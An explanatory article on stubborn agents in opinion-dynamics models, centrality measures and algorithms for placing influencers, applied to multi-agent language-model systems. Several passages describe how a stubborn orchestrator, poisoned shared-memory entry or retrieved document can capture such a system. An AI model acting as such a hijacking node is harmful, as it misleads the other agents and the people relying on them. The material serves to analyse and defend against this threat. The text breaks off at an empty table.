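# Where stubborn agents sit in a network and why hubs are capture points

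## Stubborn agents, networks and measures of a central position

A stubborn agent is a member of a network that influences others but never changes its own opinion. The idea comes from opinion dynamics, a field between sociology, control theory and statistical physics that models how people's views shift as they hear one another. Stubborn agents are also called zealots, radicals or committed agents. One such agent can move a large group because everyone else gives way a little in each round and it never does. How far and how fast the group moves can depend on the agent's position. The obvious candidate for the best position is a hub, a node that many others listen to or read.

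The same question now arises for systems in which several AI agents, usually language models with a task and some tools, exchange messages. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) treats such systems as opinion networks and argues that a single stubborn, persuasive agent can take one over. Many of these systems contain a few components that nearly every agent reads, such as an orchestrator, which assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results, or a shared memory, which several agents write to and read from. A search tool may also keep returning the same document to different agents. Any stubborn source that others repeatedly read, whether an agent, a memory entry or a document, is an anchor. Capture means gaining control of what others read from an anchor while they go on trusting it.

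### Listening and influence

In an opinion network, nodes represent agents and arcs are the directed links between them. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, draw an arc from agent j to agent i when i can see j's opinion. Each arc has a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j. Agent i's weights, including the weight $w_{ii}$ it gives itself, add up to 1.

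We can write these weights in a square table with one row and one column per agent. Row i shows whom agent i listens to, and column i shows who listens to agent i. An agent influences others only through its column, so an agent that listens to a thousand others may still influence nobody. A stubborn agent listens only to itself, so its row has a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere, but its column can still contain weights from other agents that listen to it.

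A data set in the online textbook chapter *Centrality* records who asked whom for advice among 21 employees of a small high-tech company. The HITS algorithm gives each employee one score for consulting sought-after colleagues and another for being consulted, each with a maximum of 1. Employee 15 has the highest score for consulting (1.000) and the lowest for being consulted (0.267). Employee 2 has 0.176 for consulting and the maximum for being consulted. A stubborn agent would want employee 2's position and would get little from employee 15's. Counting links without their direction would hide this difference.

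The word "hub" can mean a node that many others listen to, but in HITS it means nearly the reverse, a node that consults many others. The direction of the arcs also varies. They run from the listener to the source in the advice data, but from the source to the listener in Proskurnikov and Tempo. So the claim that "nodes with many outgoing links are influential" can be true in one paper and false in another.

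### Three rules for changing an opinion

The simplest rule is averaging. The social psychologist French proposed a version of it to measure social power, an individual's ability to control what a group ends up believing, and DeGroot later generalised it as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. In the DeGroot model every agent's next opinion is the weighted average of the opinions it sees now, its own included:

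$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Suppose three agents are in a line, and each gives equal weight to itself and its immediate neighbours. If the middle agent starts at 1 and the two outer agents start at 0, after one round the outer agents move to 1/2 and the middle agent to 1/3. Over further rounds, all three approach 3/7. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that the group's final opinion gives a weight of 3/7 to the middle agent's starting opinion and 2/7 to each of the others. The middle position carries more influence, though not overwhelmingly more in this example.

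If one of the outer agents is stubborn, with a weight of 1 on itself, the other two end up at exactly its opinion, even though it sits at the end of the line and has only one listener. Under pure averaging, a lone stubborn agent brings everyone to its opinion from any position where its influence reaches them all, and its position changes only how long that takes. If both outer agents are stubborn and the middle agent gives each a third of its weight, the middle agent settles halfway between their opinions. Position starts to affect the final opinion once something else in the network also resists change.

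The Friedkin–Johnsen model builds that resistance into every agent. Each agent averages what it hears, then mixes the result with the opinion it held at the start:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\, x_i(0)$$

*Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) calls $\lambda_i$ openness. When $\lambda_i$ is 1, the rule reduces to DeGroot's, and when it is 0, the agent never changes its opinion. Authors disagree on what to call agents with values in between. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) calls every agent with $\lambda_i$ below 1 "stubborn" and reserves "totally stubborn" for agents with $\lambda_i$ equal to 0, so only its totally stubborn agents are stubborn in the narrow sense of never changing their opinion.

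Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, derive a rule of the same form in a different way. In their model each agent incurs a penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours and another, scaled by a number $K_i$, for leaving its own starting opinion. The response that minimises the total penalty is an average in which the starting opinion has weight $K_i/(d_i+K_i)$, where $d_i$ is the agent's degree, or number of neighbours. The starting opinion therefore counts as much as $K_i$ extra neighbours who always hold it. With $K_i=1$, an agent with four neighbours gives its starting opinion a weight of one fifth, and an agent with 99 neighbours gives it one hundredth. In this version of the rule, an ordinary hub is more easily swayed than an ordinary agent with few neighbours, unless its $K_i$ grows with its degree.

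For language models, Abedini and colleagues add inertia. In each round an agent mixes its prior belief, its current belief and the beliefs of its neighbours. The prior stands for whatever the model brings from its training and its system prompt, the private instructions that a developer gives it, and a belief is a set of probabilities over the possible answers. Suppose the three ingredients have weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Once the agent has settled, its current belief no longer changes, so the inertia drops out of the balance and leaves the prior and the neighbours in the ratio 0.2 to 0.4. The agent finally gives two thirds of its weight to others. That fraction is its susceptibility, written ψ (psi). In general, with attachment γ to the prior and resistance α to peers,

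$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

An agent with a susceptibility of 0 is stubborn. If an agent's susceptibility is 1, its prior has no effect on its final view.

The voter model drops averaging altogether. Opinions are 0 or 1, like a vote, and an agent whose turn comes copies one neighbour at random. Its chance of holding opinion 1 afterwards is

$$\Pr[x_i(t+1)=1] = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

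where every neighbour has the same weight in the plain version. An agent with three of its four neighbours at 1 will switch to 1, or stay there, with probability 3/4, where a DeGroot agent with the same four neighbours and no weight on itself would move to 0.75. The two rules therefore agree on average, and both have a counterpart in random walks, which the theorems on placement exploit. They part ways in a single run. When stubborn agents hold both opinions, a DeGroot group comes to rest at a spread of fixed views. Voters in the same position can keep flipping, and what settles is the probability of finding them on either side, a result that Ghaderi and Srikant report from earlier work.

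### The naming game

The naming game models conventions that allow no compromise, such as which of two names to use for an object. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to study agents whose behaviour comes from language models. In each round, two linked agents meet, and each produces one of two candidate words after looking back at its five most recent encounters. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they differ. Each agent then adds the outcome to its memory, and another pair meets.

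Agents in the naming game get no reward for agreement across the population and remember only their own encounters, but shared conventions still emerge, both in theoretical models and in laboratory experiments with people. A stubborn agent in this game is called a committed agent, and it always produces the same word and never updates. To test how firmly a convention holds, Passaro and colleagues start with a population that agrees on one word, commit a share of the agents to the other word, and watch whether the rest switch. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs. It describes how many agents are needed to change the group's convention, whereas averaging models are used to study how far one agent shifts the group's opinion.

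Links in the naming game have no direction, because either of two linked agents can speak to the other. An agent's degree, or number of links, matters because it affects how many encounters the agent takes part in. If the simulation picks a link at random for each encounter, an agent with fifty links takes part in ten times as many encounters as an agent with five. If it picks an agent at random and then one of that agent's neighbours, the gap narrows, because an agent with few links starts as many encounters as a hub does. Part of any advantage that hubs show therefore comes from how the modeller chooses which agents meet.

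### Four meanings of "central"

Researchers have proposed many ways to score how central a node is. In *Smallest graphs with distinct singleton centers*, Brandes and Hildenbrand (2014) single out four as prototypes. Degree counts a node's connections. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Closeness is high when the sum of a node's distances to all other nodes is small. Eigenvector centrality scores a node by the scores of its neighbours, so a link to a well-connected node counts for more than a link to a poorly connected one.

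These measures can rank four different nodes as the most central in the same small network. Schoch (2022), in *netrankr*, uses an example with eleven nodes and seventeen undirected links. With the nodes lettered A to K, RDocumentation lists the links as A–K, B–D, C–E, C–K, D–H, E–I, E–K, F–G, F–H, F–J, F–K, G–I, G–J, G–K, H–I, H–J and I–J. The four top-ranked nodes score as follows, with the highest value in the whole network in bold.

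| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | **5** | 14.67 | 0.0556 | 0.845 |
| H | 4 | **16.33** | 0.0556 | 0.839 |
| F | 4 | 9.83 | **0.0588** | 0.985 |
| G | 4 | 2.67 | 0.0526 | **1.000** |

Node K has the most neighbours, but one of them, A, has no other links, and another, C, has only one other. Only H connects D and B to the rest of the network, so every shortest path between those two and the eight remaining nodes runs through H. These paths account for sixteen points of its betweenness score of 16.33. F's distances to the other ten nodes add up to seventeen steps, compared with eighteen for K and H. G has only four neighbours, but each of them has four or five links of its own.

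Schoch's example is extreme because its designers built it to make the measures disagree. In a well-known network of 34 members of a university karate club, the *Centrality* chapter finds correlations of 0.72 to 0.92 between the four measures. A node that ranks high on one will usually rank high on the others, so a finding that "central" nodes are influential may not show which kind of centrality made them influential. In a star network, where every other node is linked only to the centre, the centre ranks highest on all four measures.

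The weights in the DeGroot model define another centrality measure, French's social power. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that it resembles eigenvector centrality but uses the attention weights, where the standard measure uses unweighted links. Neither social power nor any of the four standard measures accounts for how susceptible each listener is to persuasion under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The four standard measures also ignore where other stubborn agents already sit.

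### Orchestrators, memories and documents as nodes

A document fits the definition of a stubborn agent exactly, because agents read it but nothing they conclude changes its text. In the table of weights, its row contains a single 1, on itself, and its column has an entry for every agent that retrieves it. Human networks have a near equivalent in outside media that broadcast without adapting to their audience; Abedini and colleagues cite research in which such sources pull collective opinion towards their own position. The weights fit less well, because the models mostly hold $w_{ij}$ fixed, whereas a search tool returns a document for some queries and not for others. A document's weight therefore has to represent both how often an agent retrieves it and how much the agent believes it. A few items in a database may come up for a large share of all queries, a tendency called hubness.

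A shared memory has arcs in both directions, because agents influence its contents by writing to it and are influenced by reading it. Its row in the table therefore depends on who has write permission, and its column on who has read permission. A single entry that nobody overwrites is stubborn, although the store as a whole is not, since its contents change with every write. It therefore makes sense to treat such an entry as a separate node that behaves like a document. An attacker with permission to write one entry may gain a stubborn agent with a large audience without controlling any of the agents that read it.

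An orchestrator also receives and sends information, and it decides what to pass on. Abedini and colleagues model it as the centre of a star. Each worker agent is a leaf that hears only the orchestrator, while the orchestrator takes a weighted average of all the leaves. Information from one worker can reach another only through the centre, so a stubborn orchestrator stops the workers from exchanging views as well as adding its own. The model treats what an orchestrator sends as an opinion that a worker may find more or less convincing. Many orchestrators also give instructions, and an opinion model does not capture that a worker may follow these without being convinced.

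In this star model, when the centre is stubborn, each leaf settles at a weighted average of its own prior, with weight 1 − ψ, and the centre's opinion, with weight ψ. If ψ is 0.6 and a leaf starts undecided, at 0.5, on a true claim, a centre fixed at 1 (true) brings the leaf to 0.8, and a centre fixed at 0 (false) brings it to 0.2. The pull on the leaf is equally strong in both cases because the formula has no term for accuracy. A "stabilizer" and a "hijacker" therefore occupy the same position in the network and differ only in the opinion they hold.

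## What the theorems say about where one stubborn agent should sit

Under pure averaging, as in the line of three agents, a lone stubborn agent brings its whole connected group to its opinion from any position. Abedini and colleagues point out that the agent needs neither competence nor a high reputation, because insisting on its opinion is enough.

To see why, suppose that opinions have stopped changing, and consider the agent with the highest opinion. If this agent is not stubborn, its opinion is an average of the opinions it hears. None of those is higher than its own, so they must all equal its own. The same reasoning applies to the agents it listens to, then to the agents they listen to, and so on until we reach the stubborn agent, whose opinion must therefore also be the highest. By the same argument, the stubborn agent's opinion is also the lowest, so everyone agrees with the stubborn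 agent.

Ghaderi and Srikant show that when no agent is stubborn and agents average their neighbours' opinions equally, each agent's starting opinion counts in proportion to its degree. In a star with ten leaves, the centre's starting opinion makes up half of the final consensus and each leaf's makes up a twentieth. The agents must keep a little weight on their own opinions, or opinions in a star can swing back and forth for ever. If one leaf becomes stubborn, its opinion determines the whole consensus. In this model, an agent can prevail even if it is only partly stubborn. If it gives its starting opinion a small weight and the others give theirs none, it drifts towards the group at first, but all opinions eventually converge to its starting opinion.

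The stubborn agent's influence has to reach everyone, if only through intermediaries. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) calls non-stubborn agents "oblivious" if no stubborn agent reaches them. They keep averaging among themselves, unaffected by the stubborn agent.

The other agents must also stay open to persuasion for long enough. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, let agents become harder to persuade over time. The average outcome stays the same as long as the sum of the weights that agents give to new messages grows without limit. Suppose an agent hears only the stubborn agent and gives its messages weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The gap between their opinions shrinks towards zero. If the weights are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent becomes stubborn too quickly, and the gap never falls below half its original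 size.

The group also converges to the stubborn agent's view when agents don't see each other's exact opinions. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020), in *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, find this in a version where agents express only a random yes or no, with a probability that depends on their opinion.

### When time is short

Position does change how quickly the group approaches the stubborn opinion. Suppose that in the star with ten leaves, everyone starts at 0 except a stubborn agent at 1, and each of the others adopts the plain average of its neighbours' opinions every round. A stubborn agent at the centre converts every leaf in one round. A stubborn agent at a leaf supplies only one of the ten opinions the centre averages, so the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth every two rounds. It takes 88 rounds to bring everyone within 0.01 of the stubborn opinion. After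 ten rounds the group has reached only about 0.41, so the eventual convergence has little practical meaning if the discussion stops there.

Ghaderi and Srikant calculate how this delay grows with the size of the group. With a fully stubborn agent at the centre of a star, the convergence time stays below a fixed limit however many leaves there are. In a fully connected group it grows in proportion to the number of agents, and in a ring it grows at least that fast. On a square grid, moving the stubborn agent changes the time only by a constant factor. They also suggest placing stubborn agents at high-degree nodes in networks where a few agents have very many links, but call this a heuristic that still needs proof.

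How close other agents' opinions are to the stubborn agent's during the transition can matter, as well as how long they take to reach it. In *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation*, Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019) add up the gap between the stubborn agent's opinion and everyone else's over the whole transition. This total depends on where the stubborn agent sits, although the final consensus does not.

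Results from the voter model seem to contradict the advice to take the hub when time is short. Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics*, find that an influencer facing a passive opponent does best by targeting low-degree nodes over short horizons and hubs over long ones. The results probably differ because the stubborn agent in the star example replaces the hub and has its audience from the first round, while an influencer that speaks to an existing hub has to persuade it first. A hub with 99 neighbours might give the influencer a hundredth of its attention, while an agent with one neighbour would give half.

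### Random walks and voltages

Rivals and priors affect the final opinion as well as the speed, and a random walk shows how. The walk starts at any agent and moves to one of the agents it listens to, chosen with probabilities equal to its attention weights. It repeats this step until it reaches a stubborn agent. Ghaderi and Srikant prove that the starting agent's final opinion is the average of the stubborn agents' opinions, each weighted by the probability that the walk stops there. This works because an agent's stopping probabilities are averages of those of the agents it listens to, and settled opinions follow the same rule.

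With one stubborn agent in a finite connected group, the walk can stop only at that agent and is certain to do so, which gives the takeover theorem again. In an infinite group the walk might never arrive. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) places one stubborn agent among voters on an endless line or an endless flat grid. The group moves towards the agent's opinion in both cases, with the remaining gap falling as $1/\sqrt{t}$ on the line and more slowly, as $1/\ln t$, on the grid. On grids with more than two dimensions, a single stubborn agent cannot influence everyone, because a random walk there can wander off and never reach the agent. *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model* (2021) also credits this result to Mobilia.

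An agent's prior acts as an extra stopping place for the walk. Ghaderi and Srikant attach to every partly stubborn agent a private node whose value is fixed at that agent's starting opinion. When the walk visits the agent, it may move to this node and stop. With the susceptibility ψ from Abedini and colleagues, the walk stops at the agent's own prior with probability 1 − ψ and moves on to another agent with probability ψ. A stubborn agent's influence therefore shrinks with each step of distance, because the walk may end at any agent in between.

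The same equilibrium also describes an electrical circuit. Each link is a resistor, each stubborn agent is a battery that holds its node at a fixed voltage, and an agent's final opinion is the voltage at its node. Current flows only along routes between nodes that the batteries hold at different voltages. A dead-end branch carries no current, so its whole length has the same voltage as the point where it joins the circuit. Unlike the random walk, the circuit version requires the link between two ordinary agents to have the same strength in both directions, as assumed in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues, 2013). Links from stubborn agents may run one way, so the circuit can still include a document that agents read.

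### A rival on one leaf

Now suppose a rival fixed at 0 sits on one leaf of the ten-leaf star. No agent has a prior, and we want to place a single agent fixed at 1.

If the new agent takes the hub, each of the nine remaining leaves hears only the hub and goes to 1. The rival keeps its own opinion but has no audience. If the new agent takes another leaf instead, the hub hears one leaf at 1, one leaf at 0 and eight leaves that copy the hub. Its opinion x must satisfy

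$$x = \frac{1 + 0 + 8x}{10}$$

which gives x = 0.5, and the eight regular leaves settle at 0.5 as well. In the circuit, current runs from one stubborn leaf to the other through two equal resistors, and the hub is the midpoint. The eight other leaves are dead ends. Adding a hundred more of them would leave the result at 0.5.

Vassio and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called harmonic influence. The existing stubborn agents all hold opinion 0, so everyone they reach also ends up at 0. When one more node is fixed at 1, its harmonic influence is how far the group's average opinion has moved once opinions settle. Averaged over all eleven agents in the star, the hub scores 10/11, or about 0.91, and a free leaf scores 0.5. If the rival had taken the hub first, a new agent on a leaf would persuade no one else and would score 1/11.

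Harmonic influence depends on where the rivals are, so the best position can be a node with few links. For networks without loops and with equally strong links, Vassio and colleagues prove that the best answer to a single rival at the end of a branch is the node next to it, which cuts the rival off from everyone else. In the star this node is the hub, but in other networks the best position may not be the hub. Suppose a rival fixed at 0 sits between a hub with ten leaves on one side and a chain of thirty agents on the other. An agent fixed at 1 on the hub wins the hub and its leaves, 11 of the 42 nodes. The whole chain stays at 0 because influence cannot pass through the rival. An agent placed next to the rival in the chain has only two links but eventually wins all thirty nodes of the chain. Its harmonic influence is 0.71, compared with 0.26 for the hub.

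When two or more rivals sit at the ends of branches, the best node for a new stubborn agent lies on a path between two of them. Vassio and colleagues also show that this node has at least three links if any node on those paths does. A large hub on a side branch is therefore a worse position than a smaller junction between the rivals. These results cover a single new agent. Placing several at once is harder because their audiences can overlap.

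Stubborn agents with opposing views also cause lasting disagreement, and the amount depends on the routes between them. Baumann and colleagues express this with a measure similar to the electrical resistance between two points, which is lower when many short routes connect them. They find less diversity of opinion in networks with many shortcuts and more in networks that divide into distinct communities.

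In some networks, each stubborn agent has nearly the same influence on every regular agent. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), which studies agents that meet in random pairs, shows that this happens when a random walk mixes through the network much faster than it reaches a stubborn agent. Where the walk stops then depends little on where it started. A stubborn agent's position can still matter, because the walk can be more likely to stop at one with more listeners.

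### When everyone keeps a prior

Abedini and colleagues give exact formulas for the influence share of a single stubborn agent among agents that all have priors and the same susceptibility ψ. An agent's influence share is the fraction of the group's final average opinion determined by its starting opinion. The shares of all N agents add up to 1.

For a stubborn hub with starting opinion $s_a$, the derivation takes two lines. As before, a leaf with prior $s_i$ settles at $(1-\psi)s_i + \psi s_a$. The average over the hub and its N − 1 leaves is

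$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\left[s_a + \sum_{i \neq a}\big((1-\psi)s_i + \psi s_a\big)\right]$$

Collecting everything that multiplies $s_a$ gives the hub's share:

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

The 1/N is the stubborn agent's own opinion, which counts in the average like any other, and the rest is its effect on the leaves. The formulas for the other two positions also contain $w_a$, the share of attention that the stubborn agent receives from those who hear it directly. For a member of a fully connected group, in which everyone hears everyone, the share is

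$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(N-1)\,w_a\psi}{N\,\big(1-\psi(1-w_a)\big)}$$

and for a leaf of a star whose hub is an ordinary agent it is

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w_a\psi\,\big(1+(N-2)\psi\big)}{N\,\big(1-\psi^2(1-w_a)\big)}$$

The denominators account for opinions that circulate among the ordinary agents before they settle. The leaf's formula contains ψ² because the leaf's influence passes through two agents, first the hub and then another leaf, and each passes on only part of it.

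With six agents, ψ = 0.6 and equal attention (so $w_a$ is one fifth), the stubborn agent's share of the average is about 0.67 as the hub, 0.36 as a fully connected member and 0.26 as a leaf. Each share includes the agent's own sixth of the average, or 0.17, which makes the weaker positions look more influential than they are. If the stubborn agent changes its starting opinion from 0 to 1, the other five agents move by an average of 0.60 when it is the hub, 0.23 when it is a fully connected member and 0.11 when it is a leaf. The hub therefore affects the others more than five times as much as a leaf does.

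The hub's formula does not contain $w_a$, so the hub's share does not depend on how much the leaves trust it relative to other agents. Each leaf hears only the hub, and its attention weights must add up to 1, so the hub gets all the weight. Setting $w_a$ to 1 in the fully connected formula gives the hub's formula. A leaf that becomes suspicious of the hub can protect itself only by relying more on its own prior or current belief, which lowers ψ in the model. Giving each leaf a second source would change the network, and the star formula would no longer apply.

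Group size also affects the positions differently. The table keeps ψ at 0.6. In the last column, the stubborn agent somehow keeps a fifth of its listeners' attention at every group size.

| Position of the stubborn agent | 6 agents, equal attention | 101 agents, equal attention | Very large group, equal attention | Very large group, fixed attention of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
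| Member of a fully connected group | 0.359 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.262 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.101 |

Adding agents dilutes the influence of a fully connected member or a leaf, because each newcomer takes some of the attention. A new leaf attached to a stubborn hub adds a listener without taking attention away from the hub, so the hub's share never falls below ψ.

Abedini and colleagues also calculate when the stubborn agent sets more than half of the final average. In a group of six, a hub does once ψ is above 0.4. At ψ = 0.6, a fully connected member needs more than 44 per cent of everyone's attention, and a leaf needs about 97 per cent of the hub's. In a very large star with the same ψ, a leaf could not set more than half of the average however much attention it received.

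In every group of three or more, a stubborn agent provably has the largest share as a hub, a smaller one as a member of a fully connected group, and the smallest as a leaf, if $w_a$ and ψ are the same in each case. With unequal attention, a leaf can have a larger share than a fully connected member. In the six-agent example, a leaf with 90 per cent of the hub's attention has a share of 0.48, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary member of a fully connected group. The leaf's share is still smaller than a stubborn hub's.

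Real networks rarely match either shape, and their members are not equally open to persuasion. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) gives a general formula for any set of weights. If agent i gives a weight $a_i$ to its own starting opinion, its influence share is

$$q_i = a_i y_i, \qquad \mathbf{y}^T = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^T\big(I-(I-A)W\big)^{-1}$$

where W is the table of attention weights, A is a table with the values $a_i$ on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of agents. In terms of the random walk, $y_i$ is the expected number of visits to agent i from a randomly chosen start, and $a_i$ is the chance that the walk stops on each visit. An agent needs both to have influence. The paper uses the relation in reverse, to find how stubborn each agent must be to produce a chosen set of shares.

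The general formula also shows that a stubborn agent's influence depends on how susceptible its listeners are, as well as how many it has. For example, one stubborn agent might have ten listeners, each with a susceptibility of 0.05, while another in a separate group has two, each with a susceptibility of 0.9. If nobody else influences these listeners, moving the first agent's opinion from 0 to 1 shifts its listeners' opinions by a total of 0.5, while the same change in the second agent shifts its listeners' opinions by a total of 1.8.

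### What linear models leave out

All of these averaging models are linear, so a change in the stubborn agent's opinion produces a proportional change in everyone else's. They have no tipping point at which a group that barely responded suddenly switches, but nonlinear models can have one. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a nonlinear voter model in which changing the number of zealots on opposite sides produces a phase transition, a change in the overall pattern of opinion at a critical level.

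Averages can also hide what happens in a single run. The same review reports that when there are few zealots on both sides, a large majority of voters tends to be on one side or the other. The group usually stays near an even split only when the number of zealots is above a critical value. An expected opinion of 0.5 fits both patterns.

In the models with non-negative weights, final opinions also stay within the range of the starting opinions, so discussion cannot make a group more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. Abedini and colleagues mention research on networks with antagonistic links, where agents move away from those they dislike and opinions leave that range.

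The largest simplification is that the closed-form shares take $w_a$ and ψ as given and keep them fixed, whatever the agents tell each other. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed, balanced table of weights ignores differences in rhetoric, verbosity and persuasiveness between language models. They still found that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule fits small groups of such models closely, while research they cite found that plain DeGroot averaging does not. Weights fitted to a recorded discussion might also change if a different agent took the hub, so a prediction about an untested position assumes that moving an agent changes only who hears it.

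## Algorithms for placing several stubborn agents

The placement problem is to choose k nodes to make stubborn so that the group's average opinion moves as far as possible. For one agent, we can make each node stubborn in turn, let opinions settle, and keep the node that moves the average furthest. Scoring nodes separately doesn't work for several agents, because two nodes that each move the average far on their own may influence the same people.

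Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas pose the problem in the Friedkin–Johnsen model in *Opinion maximization in social networks*. In their version, when all links have equal strength, each person's prior has the same weight as one neighbour's opinion. A campaign chooses k people and permanently fixes their expressed opinions at 1, leaving their priors unchanged, to maximize the total of all expressed opinions.

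### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Trying every possible set of nodes works only in small cases. A network of 100 nodes has about 75 million sets of five and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Gionis and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case without computing time growing similarly fast.

The hardness proof uses a network in which everyone has d neighbours and a prior of 0. An ordinary person whose neighbours are all stubborn settles at d/(d+1), the highest value possible. A person with an ordinary neighbour settles lower, because that neighbour's prior keeps its opinion below a stubborn agent's. The sum of opinions therefore reaches its maximum only if every link has a stubborn agent on at least one end. Deciding whether k nodes can cover every link is the vertex cover problem, which is itself NP-hard. An algorithm that always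 solved the placement problem quickly would also solve vertex cover quickly.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

A good approximation is possible because stubborn agents have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the total opinion when the nodes in set S are stubborn. The function f is submodular if, whenever S is contained in a larger set T,

$$f(S\cup\{v\})-f(S)\;\ge\; f(T\cup\{v\})-f(T)$$

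In words, a new agent v never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it.

Gionis and colleagues prove this with the random walk from the theorems on a single agent. If we start one walk at every node, the gain from making node j stubborn is

$$\text{gain}(j) = (1-z_j)\,R_j$$

where $z_j$ is j's opinion beforehand and $R_j$ is the expected number of walks that reach j before they stop somewhere else. Every agent already in place can raise $z_j$ and can stop walks on their way to j, so neither factor grows as the set grows. $R_j$ is also j's harmonic influence, multiplied by the size of the group, if we treat the priors and all the agents already placed as rivals.

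The greedy algorithm starts with no stubborn agents, adds the one with the largest gain, recalculates all the gains, and repeats until it has k agents. By a theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total if f is submodular, never negative and never falls when a node joins the set. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos applied this older theorem to social networks in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003).

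The argument is short. Suppose the best set of k nodes achieves a total of M, and the greedy algorithm has reached f(S) so far. Adding the whole best set to S would bring the total to at least M. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains of those k nodes add up to at least the remaining shortfall, M − f(S), so at least one of them would close 1/k of it. The greedy algorithm picks a node at least as good as that one. After k steps, the shortfall is at most

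$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k M \;<\; \frac{M}{e}$$

For two agents, the guarantee is 75 per cent of the best total, and it falls towards 63 per cent as the number of agents, k, grows. The same argument gives the same guarantee for the rise above the starting total. This second guarantee is more useful when a group already leans towards 1, because 63 per cent of the best total might then be less than the starting total.

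### Greedy choice on two linked stars

In a network of thirteen nodes, node A is the centre of a star with six leaves, and node B is linked to the same six leaves. Node C is the centre of a second star with four other leaves, and a link joins A to C. A has seven links, B has six and C has five. Every node has a prior of 0, and we can fix two nodes at 1.

The greedy algorithm first tests each node as the only stubborn agent. With A stubborn, the six shared leaves settle at 7/15, B at 0.4, C at 0.25 and C's leaves at 0.125, for a total of 4.95 including A itself. The total is 4.30 with B alone, 3.81 with C alone, and at most about 2.5 with any leaf, so the algorithm picks A.

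In the second step, we keep A fixed and try each remaining node. B would add 1.80 to the total, C 2.25, one of C's leaves 1.36, and a shared leaf 0.80. The greedy algorithm picks C, which brings the total to 7.20 and the average to 0.55. Choosing the two nodes with the most links, A and B, gives a total of 6.75 and an average of 0.52.

The gain formula explains the difference. Once A is fixed, $R_j$ is 3 for both B and C, although B had the larger value before. A has already raised B to 0.4 through their common leaves, but C only to 0.25, so the gain is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for B and 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for C.

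Simple corrections to the degree ranking do not help here. Ranking nodes by how much each achieves alone also selects A and B. So does a heuristic that Gionis and colleagues call free degree, which counts only links to nodes not yet chosen. It still counts all six of B's neighbours because none of them has been chosen, although each already hears A.

The greedy algorithm does not find the best pair, B and C, either, because it never removes a node once it has selected it. Fixing B and C gives a total of 7.50, since the shared leaves and C pull A up to 0.5 without using an agent on it. The greedy algorithm still reaches 96 per cent of that total, well above the guarantee.

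### Fixed for good or only seeded

Some placement algorithms keep a chosen node's opinion fixed, as a stubborn agent requires. Others only seed the node, which means they give it the desired opinion once and then let that opinion change like any other node's.

Kempe and colleagues study the adoption of products and ideas with two models. In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to convert each neighbour, with a set probability of success. In the linear threshold model, people adopt once the combined weight of their adopting neighbours reaches a randomly drawn personal threshold. Adoption is permanent in the basic models, for both the nodes chosen at the start and everyone they convert.

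Diminishing returns are easy to see in the cascade model if we decide in advance which attempts at conversion would succeed. A person then adopts exactly when a chain of successful links leads from a chosen node to them. Two chosen nodes that reach the same person gain only one adopter between them. The algorithm estimates the expected number of adopters by simulation, so its guarantee is 63 per cent minus an error that more simulation can make as small as desired.

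The guarantee depends on the thresholds being random. If each person instead adopts once a known share of their neighbours has, such as half, Kempe and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any meaningful fraction of the best result unless P = NP. Two agents may then together push a person over a threshold that neither could reach alone, so returns can increase instead of diminishing.

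Even-Dar and Shapira's *A Note on Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Social Networks* (2007) covers a voter model in which seeded nodes start with the opinion but keep copying random neighbours, so they can lose it in the next round. If every node costs the same to seed, a fast algorithm finds the exact solution by calculating each node's expected contribution at a chosen target time and taking the k highest. Over a long enough period, the contributions are proportional to degree, so choosing the nodes with the most links is optimal. If costs differ, an efficient algorithm can come as close to the best result as desired.

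Even-Dar and Shapira's long-run rule reverses the ranking of pairs in the two linked stars. The last column below gives the probability that all thirteen voters eventually adopt the seeded opinion when each voter counts itself among its neighbours, as in their model.

| Pair chosen | Total opinion if the pair stays fixed at 1 | Chance of takeover if the pair is only seeded |
|---|---|---|
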